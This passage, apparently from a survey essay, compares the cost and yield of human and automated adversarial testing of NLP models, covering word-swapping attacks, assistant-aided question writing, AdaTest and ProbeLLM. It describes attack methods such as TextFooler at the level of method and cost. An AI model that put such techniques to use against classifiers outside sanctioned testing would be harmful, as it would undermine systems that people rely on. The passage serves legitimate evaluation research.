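For example, suppose each attempt and each check costs $1, ignoring the cost of tools. One method fools the model in 50 of 100 attempts, but checkers confirm only half of those, and only a fifth of the confirmed failures are distinct. The 100 attempts and 50 checks cost $150 and produce five distinct failures, at $30 each. Another method fools the model in only 20 of 100 attempts, but checkers confirm 90% of those, and 80% of the confirmed failures are distinct. The 100 attempts and 20 checks cost $120 and produce about 14 distinct failures, at about $8 each.

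Published studies rarely report all of these quantities. Most leave out the cost of building the tools, and many don't measure how distinct the failures are.

### Swapping words in film reviews

The word-swapping experiment in Mozes and colleagues' *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* shows how much checking can change a comparison. Forty-three crowdworkers edited four film reviews each, and technical errors spoiled two of the 172 edited reviews. The target, a RoBERTa model, classified 93.8% of ordinary reviews correctly.

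The workers practised on easier tasks first. They fooled the model 80% of the time when they could write a review from scratch, and 86% of the time when they could swap words without having to keep the meaning. Under the full rules, which required them to preserve meaning and grammar, they succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews. Language-processing researchers who tried the same task did worse than the crowdworkers.

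Mozes and colleagues also ran four word-swapping programs on the same reviews, and other people rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. The rate of valid successes is the share of reviews that flipped the model's prediction multiplied by the share of those that kept their original sentiment.

| Who swapped the words | Reviews flipped | Flipped reviews that kept their sentiment | Yield | Mean queries per valid success |
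|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |

Before the check, people did better than BAE and Genetic, but after it they did worse than all four programs. The yields are approximate because the sentiment figures leave out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

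Keeping the sentiment of a whole review is also an easy standard to meet. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in a review that called a film one of the dullest the reviewer had ever seen, and raters still gave the altered review the most negative score possible.

People look very efficient by query count, but the count leaves out the queries used to compute the word-importance scores on their screens. For a 200-word review, those scores add about 200 queries, which would bring the total close to BAE's. Queries to a model this small also take little time compared with the participants' work. Participants spent an average of 111 minutes on the final task, or about 100 minutes for each of the roughly 48 valid successes.

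Each participant received $12.40, so a valid success cost about $11 in writers' pay. That figure is too low to guide other projects, because Mozes and colleagues had expected the work to take less than an hour and it took longer. At $12.40 an hour for the time people spent on the final task, a valid success would have cost about $21. Checking a text's sentiment cost less than 20p, since three or four raters read each text and each rater earned £1.50 per 30 texts.

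### People against a language model

In a similar experiment, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*) gave people more freedom and replaced the word-swapping programs with a language model, Meta's Llama 3.3. They asked 330 people to rewrite short personal stories, some true and some invented, so that a lie-detecting classifier would change its prediction. The model was given the same instructions. Both the people and the model could rewrite a story up to ten times and received the classifier's confidence after each try.

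People succeeded about 52% of the time both at making invented stories pass as true and at making true stories pass as invented. Llama succeeded with 90.6% of the invented stories but only 4.2% of the true ones. An analysis of the wording suggests that people deliberately added signs of lying, whereas Llama made general changes that tend to make any story sound true. An automatic search can therefore have a good average success rate and still miss nearly all the failures of one kind.

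Pfründer and colleagues dropped 37 people who had failed attention tests, and then the 70 human rewrites that raters thought fitted the original story least well. They dropped 52 of Llama's attempts for being too short and none for changing the story. Counting the excluded attempts, about 35% of the human attempts and 45% of Llama's ended in a valid success. People took a median of 26 minutes at £9 an hour, so each valid success cost about £11, not including the cost of checking.

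Like the hotel reviews, these stories don't test reasoning, and people are bad at telling true stories from invented ones. But this is a rare case in which people and a language model attacked the same target under the same rules.

### Assistants that suggest questions

A project can combine people and programs by having a program make suggestions and letting people decide what to do with them. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Models in the Loop*, using questions about Wikipedia passages. Their *generative annotation assistant* is a language model that suggests a question after the writer highlights an answer. In some versions it suggests the answer too. The writer can accept the suggestion, edit it, ask for another or ignore it, and three other people then check the result.

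The target was an ELECTRA model already trained on adversarial questions. Writers earned a bonus for fooling it but could also submit questions it answered correctly. The table compares writing without help with the fastest version of each kind of assistant.

| Help given | Median seconds per question | Verified failures | Writer's time per verified failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
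| Suggested questions | 63.9 | 6.30% | 21 minutes |
| Suggested questions and answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 minutes |

In both of these versions, the assistant tried its questions on the target beforehand and offered the ones the target answered worst. Much of the gain seems to come from this automatic search. In another version, the writers received suggestions chosen this way but weren't trying to fool a model. They still produced a verified failure every 29 minutes, almost three times as fast as people who were trying to fool the target without help.

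The times don't include checking. Three people checked every question, whether or not it had fooled the target, because the project was collecting training data. That meant about 160 checks per verified failure without an assistant, compared with about 32 for the fastest version. A team that wanted only failures could avoid most of these checks by checking only the questions that fooled the model.

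The fastest versions of the assistant trained on questions people had written for *Beat the AI*, and the 11 minutes don't include that earlier human work.

Faster writing may have produced less varied failures. Bartolo and colleagues trained a new model on the questions from each set-up and tested it on a group of outside datasets. The model trained on questions written without help scored an F1 of 58.8, while the one trained on questions from the fastest set-up scored 55.2. The second model did better on questions written to fool RoBERTa (30.3 against 26.9), which resemble the assistant's training data. So the assistant probably led people to write kinds of question that earlier writers had found.

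### AdaTest

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) leave almost all the writing to a language model. Their tool, AdaTest, works on one topic at a time, such as how a sentiment classifier handles negation. It gives GPT-3 about seven existing tests and prompts it to write dozens of similar ones. AdaTest then runs the new tests on the target model and lists the most likely failures first. A person reads the first few, keeps those that are valid and on topic, and groups them into subtopics. These tests become examples for the next batch.

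This lets a person move gradually from a test the target model passes to one it fails. One participant began with "This is not good", which the target correctly classified as negative. The participant then accepted a series of suggestions and reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the target gave a 94% probability of being positive.

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList, a tool for generating many tests from templates. Ten people with a background in machine learning spent eight minutes on each task and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. That count excludes invalid tests and near-duplicates, so it comes unusually close to measuring verified, distinct failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had already found that practitioners who used CheckList discovered almost three times as many bugs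 as those who didn't.

Another 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a commercial classifier would label as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an interface like Dynabench's. But they always used AdaTest second, when they knew the classifier better. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain at most a factor of 2.5, which would leave AdaTest at least four times as fast.

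This experiment also shows that it matters who writes the statements. Some participants wrote on behalf of people with the opposite politics. When raters who held those politics judged whether they might post the statements themselves, they said yes half as often as they did for statements by participants who shared their views. A language model can produce any number of political statements, but it takes someone from the group to say which ones its members would really write.

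AdaTest can also make the failures more varied. One bilingual user looked for English-to-Portuguese translations that got a person's gender wrong. Without AdaTest, the user combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and their jobs, and found 4 errors. With it, the user found 32 errors, using 30 subjects and 27 predicates.

The variety is still limited because each batch imitates tests the person has already accepted. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes a model that Ribeiro and Lundberg had repaired with AdaTest until new failures became hard to find. A later tool, CoDev, quickly found about five more kinds of bug for each concept they had worked on, with many failures of each kind.

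### Questions that language models write themselves

A language model can also write reasoning questions without a person choosing among them, but the results tend to be poor when researchers simply ask for hard questions. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, asked a model for 100 difficult school maths problems and read them all. They found faults in 34, such as vague wording or a wrong answer. The problems also weren't hard, since leading models of the time matched the given answers on 82% to 89% of them.

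*Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) describes a game in which models write questions to stump each other. Almost all the models were better at answering than at stumping, and most of their questions tested knowledge instead of reasoning.

Patel and colleagues got better results by building each problem from an easier one. If the answer to a problem is that Jack has four pens, the model can write a harder one that gives Jill three times as many and requires her total. The solver has to work out Jack's total first. Two other models solve each new step separately, and the program discards the step if either answer differs from the intended one. Because the steps are simple, the checkers can be reliable even when the whole problem is hard. The best model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved 65.4% of the final problems.

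The program started from 2,300 existing problems and made up to 45 attempts to extend each one. These attempts, about 100,000 in all, produced only around 1,500 longer problems. Patel and colleagues then threw out most of those that a small model could solve, which left 500. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this filter raises the share of wrong answer keys, and nobody checked all the problems by hand.

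*VeriGeo* (2026) describes a system in which language models write geometry questions and a program verifies them. Its results show why the price of an attempt can mislead. The program rejected only 9.78% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts, the lowest share of five models, but Qwen3.5-plus cost less per accepted question. GPT-5.4-mini had a low total bill but was poor value because so little of its output passed. These figures are all for valid questions, which a model doesn't necessarily get wrong.

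*ProbeLLM* gives the clearest figures for the cost of finding failures. GPT-5.2 writes the questions and uses web search and code to find the correct answers. The program alternates between new topics and small variations on questions that have already caused errors. Each test costs less than 10 cents, and judging the answers takes roughly 30% of the tokens.

DeepSeek-V3.2 failed about 42% of the questions aimed at it, so each apparent failure cost at most 24 cents. *ProbeLLM* sorted similar failures into ten groups averaging 10.8 failures each, so each distinct pattern cost about $2.60. The true figure is higher, because some failures fitted no group and the total cost excludes any checking by people. The search still found more patterns than existing benchmarks, which produced four groups for the same model.

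Researchers have other ways to measure variety. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a program that learns to write questions about photographs that a target model will get wrong. It measures variety by the entropy of the questions' first two words,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of questions with opening i. If every question begins "How many", H is 0, and if eight openings are equally common, it is 3. This is easy to compute but superficial, since "How many" could introduce a counting question or a long calculation. The failure rate in the same work counts only valid questions, so it doesn't show how many invalid ones the program had to write along the way.

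None of this work compares language models with human writers on the same reasoning task. The figures show that using models to write adversarial inputs is now very cheap, but not whether people would have found different failures.

### When failures become rare

As models improve, people need more attempts to find each failure. Among questions that crowdworkers wrote without help, the share that produced verified failures fell from 8.8% against RoBERTa to 1.86% against the ELECTRA model in *Models in the Loop*. Bartolo and colleagues attribute the drop partly to stricter checking and partly to a stronger model.

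Checking gets more expensive too. Let r be the share of attempts that are real failures, and b the share that only look like failures because the question or its answer key is faulty. Ignoring duplicates and tools, each verified failure costs

w/r + c(1 + b/r).

If 20% of attempts produce a real failure and 5% produce an apparent failure that is actually the writer's mistake, a verified failure takes five attempts and 1.25 checks on average. If the model improves until only 1% of attempts produce a real failure, and writers make as many mistakes as before, a verified failure takes 100 attempts and six checks. Something similar happened in Adversarial NLI, where real failures became rarer while unconfirmed ones stayed at about one item in ten.

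Fooling stronger models also requires more expert writers, and experts need practice. At the 2022 contest, none of the questions that Romero Diaz and colleagues wrote alone in their first session fooled the model, but 61% of those in their fourth did. They did best on familiar subjects. All four of their science questions fooled the model, compared with only five of their 14 questions about video games. Many of their questions were unnatural, so some of that effort went into failures of little value.

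People who write expert questions for prizes also need colleagues who can check their answers. A writer can start from a known result and work backwards to a question, as Patel and colleagues' program does, but an independent checker has to solve the problem from the beginning. Checking a film review costs pennies, but the answer to a research-level problem could easily take longer to check than the problem took to write.

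When questions are written automatically, checking them accounts for even more of the total cost. *ProbeLLM* found that as the GPT and Mistral models improved, their failures shifted to niche subjects such as hyperfine splitting, a small effect in atomic physics. If a physicist earning $60 an hour needs ten minutes to check such a question, the check costs $10, about 40 times as much as finding an apparent failure of DeepSeek-V3.2, so a cheaper search would hardly change the total.

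Verifying failures takes less work if people write only questions whose answers a program can check. This works for arithmetic, geometry and code, but it leaves out questions that depend on what people mean or would consider reasonable. People can also write questions whose answers anyone can easily check, as Google DeepMind did for Humanity's First Exam. People's time is probably best spent choosing what to search for and judging whether a failure is real, while a program writes most of the drafts.

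The figures below come from different tasks and target models, so they show the scale of the costs and don't rank the methods.

| Method | Source | Cost | Coverage | What explains the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People swap words | Mozes and colleagues | About 100 minutes of writing per valid success | Single words in film reviews | The edit and its effect on the model's confidence |
| TextFooler swaps words | Mozes and colleagues | 515 queries per valid success | Single words in film reviews | The edit only |
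| Crowdworkers write questions | Bartolo and colleagues | 81 minutes of writing per verified failure | Any question that a passage answers | Nothing beyond the question and answers |
| Crowdworkers use an assistant | Bartolo and colleagues | 11 minutes of writing per verified failure, at best | Probably narrower than without help | Nothing beyond the question and answers |
| Experts write questions alone | Romero Diaz and colleagues | 26 minutes per success, before outside checking | Best on subjects the writer knows | The writer's guess about the cause |
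| AdaTest | Ribeiro and Lundberg | A fifth of the time per failure that experts needed with CheckList | Varied, but missed about five kinds of bug per concept | Topics that the person names and organises |
| *ProbeLLM* | *ProbeLLM* | Under 10 cents per test, before human checking | 10 to 19 groups of failures for each of four models | A model-written description of each group |
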